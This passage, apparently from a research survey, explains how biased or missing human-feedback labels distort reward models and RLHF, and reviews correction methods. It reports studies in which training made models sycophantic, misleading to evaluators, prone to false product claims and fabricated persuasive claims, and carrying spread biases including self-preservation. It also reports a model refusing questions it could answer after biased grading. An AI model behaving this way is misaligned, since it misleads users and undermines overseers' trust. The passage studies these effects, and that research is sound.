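Their second experiment comes closer to the case where some combinations of rater's objective and prompt type have no labels at all. In an early Anthropic dataset, raters judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another set, designed to elicit harmful behaviour, for harmlessness, so each type of prompt was always paired with the same objective. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the harmlessness of responses to ordinary requests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often objective and prompt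 type matched, and trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons each.

When objective and prompt type were unrelated, the models correctly predicted 60.0% to 63.7% of the labels on mismatched combinations. When the two coincided completely, accuracy fell to between 53.5% and 54.9%, only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy on matched combinations was 64.1% to 68.4%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the drop.

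One design added a second network to predict the rater's objective from the model's internal representation of the text, and training penalised the model when the prediction was correct. This helped when the training data included a few mismatched examples. With 10% of them in training, accuracy on mismatched combinations was 58.9%, against 55.9% for the basic model. With none, the design gave no advantage.

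All the labels on mismatched combinations were synthetic, while those on matched combinations came from the original dataset. The models trained without mismatched examples were therefore also trained without synthetic labels, so some of the drop may come from the change in label source. The researchers also gave the models each rater's objective, which a real developer often would not know.

Meta's data suggest that real reward models are also less accurate on new comparisons. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 reached 72.5% accuracy on that month's comparisons of existing conversations, but only 56% to 58% on batches from the following three months. On live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%. The cause is uncertain because the models, the traffic and the annotators' questions all changed over time.

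### How missing pairs change the ranking

Missing comparisons can also change how a reward model ranks responses that raters have judged. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked a blunt answer (A) first, a diplomatic answer (B) second and a vague answer (C) third, and 40% ranked them B, C, A. With equal numbers of all three pairwise comparisons, the reward model ranked B first.

If nobody compares B with C, the remaining data show A beating B and C by 60% to 40% each. The model can fit both results exactly by scoring A 0.41 above both B and C. A now ranks first, and B and C tie, although every rater prefers B to C.

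| Missing comparison | Learned order |
|---|---|
| None | B, A, C |
| B with C | A, then B and C level |
| A with C | A, B, C |
| A with B | B, A, C |

The raters answer sincerely in every row. When there are equal numbers of A–B and A–C comparisons, B ranks first only if there are more than a third as many B–C comparisons as A–B comparisons.

A developer could easily leave out B–C comparisons. They might seem a waste of money, since everyone gives the same answer, or a length filter might remove them if B is much longer than C. The chance that C appears in a comparison then depends on which response it would be paired with. Gölz and colleagues found no upper limit on the worst-case loss under this kind of sampling.

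### What a developer can do that a court cannot

A developer who notices that B–C comparisons are missing can pay a rater to make them later, because both responses are still on file. A court can't fill in its missing data this way, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

Developers can also choose prompts, pairs and raters at random, so that they know the probability of each selection, which inverse probability weighting requires. For example, a developer who suspects that a filter removes one group's opinions can send a random sample of the rejected pairs to new raters. An extra comparison costs a few dollars, whereas the equivalent in bail would be to release some defendants at random, which puts the public at risk.

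Random assignment solves only the selection problem. If 60% of a group of raters are wrong about the paracetamol dose, about 60% of a random sample of that group will be wrong too.

Developers cannot collect every missing judgement. They can ask a random sample of users for feedback but cannot make them answer. A hired rater can read the conversation later but may not know what the user needed, so the rater's judgement is a different label from the user's. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to examine whether users of Anthropic's Claude like conversations that could disempower them, such as by leading them to false beliefs. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and the researchers had no data on how the users would have rated different responses.

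Ratings are also missing for responses that the model never produces, and random sampling from the model will not find them. Developers can fill part of this gap. At Meta, annotators rewrote poor responses, and experts designed instructions that made a model produce alternatives. But these methods cover only the kinds of response that somebody thinks of.

### Is there a counterpart to contraction?

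Contraction compares an algorithm with a strict judge by using the records of a more lenient one. The same method could work for human feedback, where some reviewers are also stricter than others. Suppose a data company randomly assigns batches of comparisons to two quality reviewers, one who keeps 60% and one who keeps 80%. To test an automatic filter, an analyst could have it remove a quarter of the comparisons the lenient reviewer kept, which leaves 60% of the original batch, and then check whether these contain fewer errors than the strict reviewer's 60%. The analyst would count errors against an independent standard, such as verified facts. This is usually unnecessary, because a developer who has kept the rejected labels can check them directly.

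Contraction would be more useful for voluntary feedback, where the missing judgements are harder to buy. However, users who click often are not equivalent to lenient judges, because they are deciding whether to reveal their own opinions rather than whether to release someone else. They may like different things from silent users, even if responses are assigned to users at random.

A better counterpart is the interface, which a developer can vary at random. Suppose some users see only a small button and 1% of them respond, while others see a direct question and 30% respond. If 60% of those who answer the question are satisfied, satisfaction among all users is between 18% and 88%, depending on what the 70% who don't answer think. With the small button alone, the range would be 99 percentage points wide, because 99% of users don't respond.

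## What changes when a model is trained to maximise the biased reward?

If a court tool estimates a defendant's risk at 58% when it is really 50%, the error stays at eight percentage points however often judges consult the tool. It may change the decision for a defendant near the cutoff, but not for one far from it. With a reward model, developers train the policy to produce more of whatever the model scores highly, so a small error in the scores can cause a large change in the responses.

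The training also penalises distance from its starting point, the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to be maximised as:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy. The number β sets the strength of the training, since a larger β makes the penalty smaller. (In the earlier formula for distortion, β meant something else, the reliability of users' choices.) The best possible policy is then:

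π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(βr(x,y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(β × reward gap).

In the earlier example of raters with different tastes, a response with bullet points got a reward 0.32 higher than an equally good one without them. If nothing else affects the reward, training has these effects:

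| Strength of training | Odds of bullet points multiplied by | Share with bullet points, if 50% before | Share with bullet points, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.38 | 58% | 13% |
| β = 5 | about 5 | 83% | 36% |
| β = 10 | about 25 | 96% | 74% |

If a policy starts out using bullet points in 50% of its responses, training at β = 1 raises that to 58%, the rate at which raters chose the bulleted response. Training at β = 5 raises it to about 83%.

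### When does a behaviour become more common?

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for any behaviour that a response may or may not show. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The policy formula weights each response by exp(βr)/Z, so the rate of the behaviour after training is the base policy's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original rate gives:

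change in rate = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's own responses. Because Z is positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(βr) among those responses. This can happen even if the reward model does not reward the behaviour itself, as long as responses with the behaviour tend to score well for some other reason.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the formula becomes:

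change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the behaviour's rate before training, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among responses with the behaviour, and m₀ is the average among the rest. Strong enough training can make a rare behaviour common. With a reward gap of 0.32 and β = 10, a style that appeared in 1% of responses would appear in 20%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification is effectively eliminated when the base policy almost never shows the behaviour, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero, but this is true only if the training is fairly weak.

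The effect of weak training depends on the average reward of each kind of response, but as training gets stronger, its effect depends increasingly on the few responses with the highest rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base policy agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. Every agreeing response has a reward of 1. Of the correcting responses, 99% have a reward of 0, and 1% are excellent and have a reward of 3. Agreement has a much higher average reward, and at β = 1 the policy agrees 70% of the time. At β = 3, most of the policy's responses are excellent corrections, and agreement falls to 20%. Stronger training can also shift a policy from correction to agreement if a few agreeing responses have extremely high rewards.

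### Choosing the best of several responses

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. The corresponding theorem is:

change in rate = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. When N = 16, a response at the 90th percentile (U = 0.9) has a weight of U^15 = 0.21, while a response at the median (U = 0.5) has a weight of 0.00003.

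This formula uses ranks, so the size of the reward gap matters only if it changes the order of the responses. If half of all responses have bullet points and nothing else affects the reward, the highest-reward response of four has bullet points 94% of the time, whether the gap is 0.32 or 0.01. In practice, other differences between responses would often outweigh a gap of 0.01.

### When do raters' choices reward agreement?

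Shapira and colleagues apply these results to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. Only comparisons between an agreeing response, y₁, and a correcting one, y₀, can show which kind raters favour. The researchers summarise such comparisons in a bias statistic:

B(x) = average of ln[P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁)]

B is the average log-odds that raters choose a response that agrees with the user over one that corrects them. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, B equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. In that case, a positive B means that weak training on the reward makes the policy more sycophantic.

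B can be negative even if raters choose agreement most of the time, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for a plausible response and −4.60 for an absurd one, so the average is −0.09.

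Even when B is negative, however, training can increase agreement. In this example, the policy formula gives less agreement only while β is below about 0.1. At β = 1, a policy that began by agreeing half the time would agree 57% of the time, because training almost eliminates the absurd responses and makes the plausible ones more common.

When preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned gap can be negative even though B is positive. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses and circular preferences in which B is 0.316 and the learned gap is −0.066. They prove that a positive B guarantees a positive gap if B is large enough compared with the model's average error in predicting these choices.

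Raters may prefer agreement to a correct answer because they find it kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions make the bias worst when people rate answers to their own prompts. The dispute about the paracetamol dose shows how this could happen. If half the raters come from each group, 60% choose the correct dose, and the reward gap is 0.41 in its favour. If people in the second group rate the answers to their own questions, only 40% choose the correct dose, and the gap is 0.41 in favour of the wrong one. A reward model could learn to treat their prompts differently if the prompts reveal the belief, for example because the user mentions having heard that the limit is 6 grams.

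The conjecture is untested. A direct test would ask both the author of each prompt and an independent rater to compare the same responses.

### A test on public reward models

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with a misleading hint from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges a correct answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses after being told to agree with the user and 64 after being told to correct any mistake. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128.

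On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave agreeing responses a higher average reward than corrections. The proportion was similar for reward models of different sizes and designs.

The researchers next applied best-of-N sampling to responses from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

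The instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content, so the agreeing responses could have scored well for being encouraging or confident. The experiment did not control for length or tone. It also tested only the last part of the theory. It started with finished reward models and did not measure B in the human comparisons used to train them, so it cannot show that raters caused the preference for agreement.

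The theorems also assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. Real reward models learn from limited data, and training only approximates the best policy. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could change the predicted effects.

### A harmless preference can spread a harmful habit

Under the covariance rule, training can make a behaviour more common even if raters do not like it, as long as it tends to appear in good responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a language model to demonstrate this. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good response that included the word "AI" or a poor response without it.

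The researchers sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a training pair. In 41.2% of these pairs, only the winner contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the loser did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%.

A reward model trained on the comparisons learned to favour responses containing the word "AI". It scored the response with the word higher in 76.9% of 1,000 new pairs with otherwise similar content. GPT-4.1, whose rankings had trained it, ranked the version *without* the word higher in 79.4% of similar pairs. The comparisons recorded which response was better but not why, so the reward model learned the opposite preference to GPT-4.1's.

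Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. In further experiments with best-of-N sampling, the researchers tested nine other biases, including sexism, brand promotion and a wish for self-preservation, and all nine became more common.

There are two ways for such a habit to spread, and Hahm and colleagues tested them separately:

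- **Through the policy's own responses.** The researchers selected responses with four outside reward models that had no preference for "AI". The word still became more common, because the responses containing it really were better.
- **Through the reward model.** They used the biased reward model to train two ordinary language models in which "AI" was not linked to quality. The share of responses with the word rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

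These increases are much smaller than the rise to nearly 100%, which suggests that the link in the policy's own responses caused much of that rise. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in other ways. An audit that finds no bias in the reward model therefore does not rule out a biased policy.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between "AI" and quality, and they leave open whether harmful links of this strength arise in normal training. When the link was weaker, with responses containing "AI" only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling still raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33%. The frequency did not rise when responses with and without the word were about equally good.

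### How does this loop compare with the one in policing?

Training on human feedback creates a loop like the one in predictive policing. The current policy determines which responses raters compare, and developers use those comparisons to train the next policy.

However, the policing loop can start even when areas do not really differ, because in the urn model of Ensign and colleagues each discovery makes another visit to the same area more likely. By contrast, comparing two responses gives neither an advantage just for being the more common kind. This may be why "AI" did not spread when it was unrelated to quality.

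Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of training, each time adding comparisons of responses from the best policy so far and then restarting from the original language model. Nearly all the new responses contained "AI", so few of the new comparisons set a response with the word against one without it. This diluted the preference for the word in the data. By the fifth round the word spread much more slowly, but the quality of the responses also improved more slowly. This dilution doesn't happen to the police records in the urn model, because more visits to an area always add more crimes to its record.

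### From partial doubt to blanket refusal

Maximising the reward can also exaggerate group-dependent error. Yue and Vance (2026) found this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, where they trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The groups were kinds of question, and the graders were AI judges, answer keys or fixed rules rather than human raters. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, "I don't know" earned 0.5 and a rejected answer earned 0.

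When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question but rarely made a related mistake on new ones. Rejecting many correct answers in one category had a wider effect. One judge rejected 84% of a model's correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 46% of its correct answers about the capitals of present-day states. After training with this judge, the model refused to answer 89% of the questions about former states that it had previously answered correctly, but only 5% of those about present-day states.

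The reward scheme probably explains this. At those rejection rates, a correct answer about a former state receives an average reward of 0.16, which is less than the reward for "I don't know". A correct answer about a present-day state receives 0.54, which is slightly more. A policy that maximises reward should therefore refuse nearly all questions about former states and almost none about present-day states, although the judge's rejection rates differed by only 38 percentage points.

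In one experiment, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on the model's correct answers to 12 of the 750 training questions, all 12 about former states, from "accept" to "reject". This raised refusals on new questions about former states from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and overall refusal rates did not reveal this kind of loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it either, because the judges had the same doubt.

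The models could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", the models correctly answered at least 90% of the questions about former states that they had refused to answer.

### Does approval rise without correctness?

If raters approve of some wrong answers, training for approval could make a policy more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten to judge each program.

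After training, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators also accepted more wrong outputs. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers they judged correct rose from 41% to 65%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the experiment's set-up. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic, since human evaluators often cannot check everything.

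Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test does not fully support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Together, the two studies show that training improved accuracy when the reward model had the information to recognise a correct answer.

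Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case in which the buyer could not check the answer. An AI assistant in a simulated shop advised people who could see only the prices of products. The researchers compared a language model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction:

| What the assistant knew about the feature the buyer wanted | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
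|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of an unfounded claim by about 21 and the odds of a false one by about 16. In the policy formula, these increases correspond to a value of about 3 for β times the reward gap. The model's claims changed much more than its estimates of what was true, so the increases do not seem to come from new errors in those estimates. An AI judge classified the claims, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

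Rewarding persuasion has similar effects, though their size varies widely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using a reward model made chatbots 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. When the listener was stubborn, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six.

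The best-known case in a widely used product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. The user trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that the training had rewarded.

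Further training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two pairs of models, with each pair built on the same underlying language model. Sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold from Meta's Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, which differed in their later training, but rose 3.6-fold when developers turned Mistral into Zephyr by training it directly on comparisons. The covariance rule allows both outcomes because the direction of change depends on which responses the training rewards.

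## Which corrections work for rater judgements, and what must be known to use them?

A developer cannot tell from raters' comparisons alone which ones are wrong, so every correction needs further knowledge. The developer may know how often raters make mistakes, who the raters are, the right answers to some questions, or how to detect an unwanted feature in a response. Each of these lets the developer correct a different fault.

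### A known flip rate

As shown earlier, random flips at a rate ε turn a true preference p into a recorded preference q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. A developer who knows ε can solve this for p:

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

With a flip rate of 10%, for example, a recorded preference of 74% corresponds to a true preference of 0.64/0.8 = 80%.

Most comparisons have only one rater, so the developer has no q for each pair and has to correct the training loss instead. Write L(w,l) for the ordinary loss on a comparison with recorded winner w and recorded loser l. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a replacement in 2024:

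[(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)]/(1 − 2ε)

L(l,w) is the loss with the label reversed. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε. Averaged over both cases, the coefficients of the loss for the wrong direction cancel, and those for the right direction add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1. The corrected loss therefore equals, on average, the loss on labels without flips.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. At a flip rate of 30%, the developer divides by 0.4, so a margin of error of about 10 percentage points from 100 comparisons grows to about 24 points.

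Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the correction on a small language model trained directly on comparisons. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random, then used a reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those of a model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean the flips had done no harm. Without correction, the win rates were 46%, 42% and 35%, respectively. With the correction set to the exact flip rate, they were 49%, 47% and 40%, so the correction recovered only part of the loss.

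### When flip rates differ between groups

Applying the same correction to different groups of raters can increase the difference between them. Suppose 80% of careful raters in each of two groups would prefer the same kind of response, but one group flips 10% of its choices and the other flips 30%. A developer who knows only the average flip rate corrects both groups' choices as if each had flipped 20%.

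| | Group that flips 10% | Group that flips 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded preference | 74% | 62% |
| After correction at 20% | 90% | 70% |
| After separate corrections | 80% | 80% |

The pooled correction widens a false difference of 12 percentage points to 20. It gives 90% for one group and 70% for the other, which average to the correct 80%, so a check on the combined data would miss the error. If the true preference were 95%, the more careful group would record 86%, which the pooled correction would turn into an impossible 110%. In training, the corrected loss would then keep falling as the reward gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

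Wang and colleagues correct risk predictors using known error rates, with separate rates for each group and for positive and negative cases within it. Their second method relaxes the requirement to know these rates. For human feedback, a developer can estimate the rates by mixing questions with known answers into each group's work. With 200 such questions, an estimated error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. This works for questions of fact but not for questions of tone, which have no known right answer.

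Direction matters as much as group. In the earlier example of long and short responses, raters who prefer the short one choose wrongly 30% of the time and the others 10% of the time, which turns a true preference of 45% for the long response into a recorded 57%. Overall, 21% of choices are wrong. Correcting at that single rate gives 0.36/0.58 = 62%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. A developer who knows both rates can instead subtract the 30% and divide by 1 − 0.1 − 0.3:

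(0.57 − 0.3)/0.6 = 45%

### Estimating a flip rate for each comparison

If the chance of a mistake depends on the responses, a developer can try to estimate it from their features. Xu and colleagues do this with a method called FA-DPO, for which they use the loss:

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice, and ε is the estimated flip rate for that comparison. A logistic regression calculates ε from response length and the other features mentioned earlier. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model.

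The loss reduces the influence of labels to which the model gives a low probability. At an estimated flip rate of 20%, a label with a probability of 90% keeps 73% of its usual weight in training, while one with a probability of 10% keeps 23%. If the estimated rate is 50%, labels have no influence, and if it is higher, the method trains on the opposite labels.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and correct estimates of the flip rates, the method learns the same preferences as it would from unflipped labels. They also prove that the estimates converge quickly, but only if the model already predicts the true preferences exactly, so neither proof covers the case where the flip rates and the preferences are both unknown.

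When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in one dataset, a small model trained with FA-DPO correctly predicted 71% of unflipped test labels, compared with 52% for ordinary training and 54% for the best of four other methods. But they had chosen the flips with a formula based on length and the other features that the method was designed to use. They made the task harder by giving the method only length, but they still flipped every pair above a fixed threshold, and real mistakes may be much less regular.

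FA-DPO is also poorly suited to directional bias. Its features include the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differ, but not which response is longer. It can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly, but not that they more often err in favour of the longer response.

### What one judgement can reveal

Luo and colleagues dispense with the features and give every comparison its own reliability weight, v, between 0 and 1. Their method, RW-DPO, models the probability of the recorded choice as:

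vp + (1 − v)(1 − p)

A weight of 1 means the label is trusted, ½ means it is uninformative, and 0 means it is reversed. The method starts with ordinary training and all weights at 1. It then compares each label with the model's prediction. Labels that match the prediction, or conflict with it only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1, while labels that conflict with it strongly lose weight. The method then retrains the model with the new weights and repeats the process.

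There is a limit to what any such method can find out. Suppose a developer somehow knew the true reward gap, d, between two responses, and thought beforehand that a flip was as likely as not. Luo and colleagues prove that the developer's best guess about whether one recorded choice was flipped would still be wrong with probability:

1/(1 + exp|d|)

When two responses' rewards differ by 1.39, 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. When the responses are equally good, raters split evenly. To identify every flipped label among 10,000 comparisons, a developer would need every gap in reward to exceed about 9.2, where 99.99% of raters agree.

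An unusual choice may be a mistake or a minority taste. If 80% of raters prefer response A and 10% of choices are flipped at random, 26% of recorded choices are for B. Only 31% of those are flips, and the rest come from people who prefer B. A developer who reversed every unusual choice would mostly erase real preferences, and would most harm groups whose tastes differ from the majority's.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues show what happens when mistakes follow a pattern. They concentrated the flips on comparisons with high values of a feature that had nothing to do with quality. They then measured the angle between the learned preferences and the true ones, where 0° is perfect and 90° means no relation. When the features had a skewed distribution, the results were:

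| Share of labels flipped | Ordinary training | RW-DPO | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

At 40%, no method recovered the right direction. The test favoured the methods, because the researchers tuned each one on a separate set of comparisons with correct labels. A developer with biased raters may not have such a set.

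RW-DPO looked better on the language model, where all the added flips were random. Its win rate against the model trained on the original labels was 53% to 55%, however many labels were flipped. A rival method, PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), did equally well. It treats each comparison as a mixture of a correct label, a flipped label and a tie, in proportions that depend on the current model's prediction. But in Luo and colleagues' test, the share of PLC-DPO's correction that went to flipped labels was no higher than chance, and at least half of the labels RW-DPO flagged had not been flipped. Both methods also beat ordinary training when no flips had been added. Much of their advantage may therefore come from gentler training on difficult comparisons rather than from finding mistakes.

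These methods use a model trained on the labels to judge those same labels. If most raters favour long responses, the model will learn to score long responses higher. The labels it contradicts will then include those from raters who resisted the bias, and giving these labels less weight makes the bias stronger. Luo and colleagues' guarantee requires the initial model to point in roughly the right direction, and they note that label flips that depend on a feature can break this condition even when they affect only a minority of labels.

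### Several ratings from known raters

A developer who knows who made each choice, and has several raters judge the same comparisons, can estimate how reliable each rater is. The standard method comes from the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who published it in 1979 for medical records in which clinicians disagree. It has four steps:

1. Take the majority's choice on each comparison as the provisional answer.
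2. Estimate each rater's error rate from how often they differ from the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose one rater has an error rate of 10% and two others have error rates of 30%. If the first chooses response A and the others choose B, a majority vote would pick B. But when the error rates are taken into account, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7)² = 1.65, so A has a 62% chance of being the right answer.

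It may seem odd that error rates can be estimated without any known answers. The information comes from how often raters agree. If their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, two raters with error rates e₁ and e₂ agree with probability:

½ + ½(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

In the example, the first rater agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 58% of the time. These three agreement rates are enough to work out each rater's error rate. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that Luo and colleagues mention, extends the idea to the Bradley-Terry formula with one reliability weight per rater.

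The method has to assume that most raters are right more often than not, because the formula gives the same agreement rate, 52%, for two raters who are each wrong 40% of the time and for two who are each wrong 60% of the time. This assumption can fail in the dispute about the paracetamol dose, where 60% of the second group choose the wrong figure. If most raters come from that group, the method will take the wrong dose as the answer and count the accurate raters as unreliable.

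Dawid and Skene's method can detect a directional bias that only some raters have. To detect a bias towards length, the developer would record each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "A" or "B", and estimate each rater's error rate separately for each direction. The error rates would show which raters favour length more than their colleagues do. If all raters favour length equally, the bias becomes part of the estimated answers and the method cannot detect it.

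When the target is what users prefer, error rates may be the wrong thing to estimate. In the dispute about tone, the method would treat the less common taste as a mistake, and filtering out inconsistent raters might do the same. A better correction is to reweight the raters to match the users, as pollsters do with unrepresentative samples.

In the earlier example, the first group made up half of the raters but only 30% of users. Each of its choices should count 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times, and each choice from the second group 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times. These weights lower the share choosing response A from 60% to the correct 52%. In training, the developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weight of its rater's group.

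Reweighting requires the developer to know each rater's group and each group's share of users. It also assumes that a group's raters choose as its users would. This may not hold if the people who apply for the job are unusual for their group, even when comparisons are assigned to raters at random. Reweighting cannot correct for a group with no raters, and its results are unstable when a group has very few. If a group forms 30% of users but supplies 3% of comparisons, each of its choices counts ten times, and 1,000 comparisons contain roughly as much information as 285 from a representative sample.

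Reweighting cannot remove a bias that every group shares, because any mixture of the groups will also have that bias. Reweighting can also make a reward model less truthful. In the dispute about the dose, the same weights would reduce the correct figure's reward advantage from 0.41 to 0.08, because users are more likely than raters to believe the wrong figure.

### A small set of trusted labels

A developer can detect a bias that raters share if some of the same comparisons also have trusted labels, for example from careful experts or an independent standard. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for combining a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. Their cheap labels come from AI models or simulations, and their trusted ones are mostly human choices. The mathematics does not depend on who supplies the labels, so the method could also combine ordinary raters'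 labels with experts' labels, but they did not test this.

The correction uses a large sample for precision and a small one to measure the bias. Suppose ordinary raters chose the response with bullet points in 58% of 10,000 comparisons. In a further 100 comparisons, ordinary raters chose it 60% of the time and experts 52%. The ordinary raters were therefore 8 percentage points too favourable in the small sample, and subtracting this from 58% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

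ABC-Align applies the same logic at every step of training. It calculates three gradients, each of which is the change to the model that would best reduce the loss on a batch of examples:

- g₁, from trusted labels on a small batch
- g₂, from cheap labels on the same small batch
- g₃, from cheap labels on a large batch

It then changes the model according to:

g₂ + a(g₁ − g₂) + b(g₃ − g₂)

The difference g₁ − g₂ measures the bias of the cheap labels. The value of a sets how much of this bias the formula removes, leaving a share 1 − a. The value of b affects only the random variation. With a = 1 and b = 1, the formula becomes g₃ + (g₁ − g₂), the full correction in the bullet-point example.

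Leaving some bias can be sensible because a difference measured on a few examples is itself uncertain. If the large batch is very large, the best value is:

a = B²/(B² + S/n)

B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted labels in the batch, and S is the variation in the trusted gradient that the cheap labels cannot predict. If B² and S/n are equal, the method should remove half of the measured bias. With four times as many trusted labels, it should remove 80%. A developer does not know B or S, so the method adjusts a and b during training by comparing two halves of the trusted batch.

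In the most relevant experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained the final scoring layer of a reward model on a public preference dataset. They kept the human label for 5% of the comparisons and used labels from weaker reward models for the rest. The weaker models' labels differed from human labels mainly on matters such as length and formatting. The table gives accuracy at predicting new human choices.

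| How often the cheap labels agreed with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Simple pooling hurt performance when the cheap labels were poor, while ABC-Align improved on the trusted labels in every row. In the last row, the cheap labels came from an untrained scoring layer and agreed with people no more often than chance. They should have added almost nothing, so some of the five-point gain may have another cause, such as steadier training.

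The method also worked when the trusted source was an independent standard, in this case correctness checks on school mathematics problems. A language model trained with these checks for 5% of the problems and a reward model's scores for the rest solved 72% of new problems, 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with the next-best method.

The trusted comparisons must be a random sample from the same pool as the others. A set of verified mathematical answers, for example, cannot be used to measure how much raters favour a cheerful tone. The method also corrects only the average bias, so it may do little for a small group. If a group writes 3% of the prompts, 1,000 trusted comparisons will include about 30 from that group, too few to measure a modest bias specific to it.

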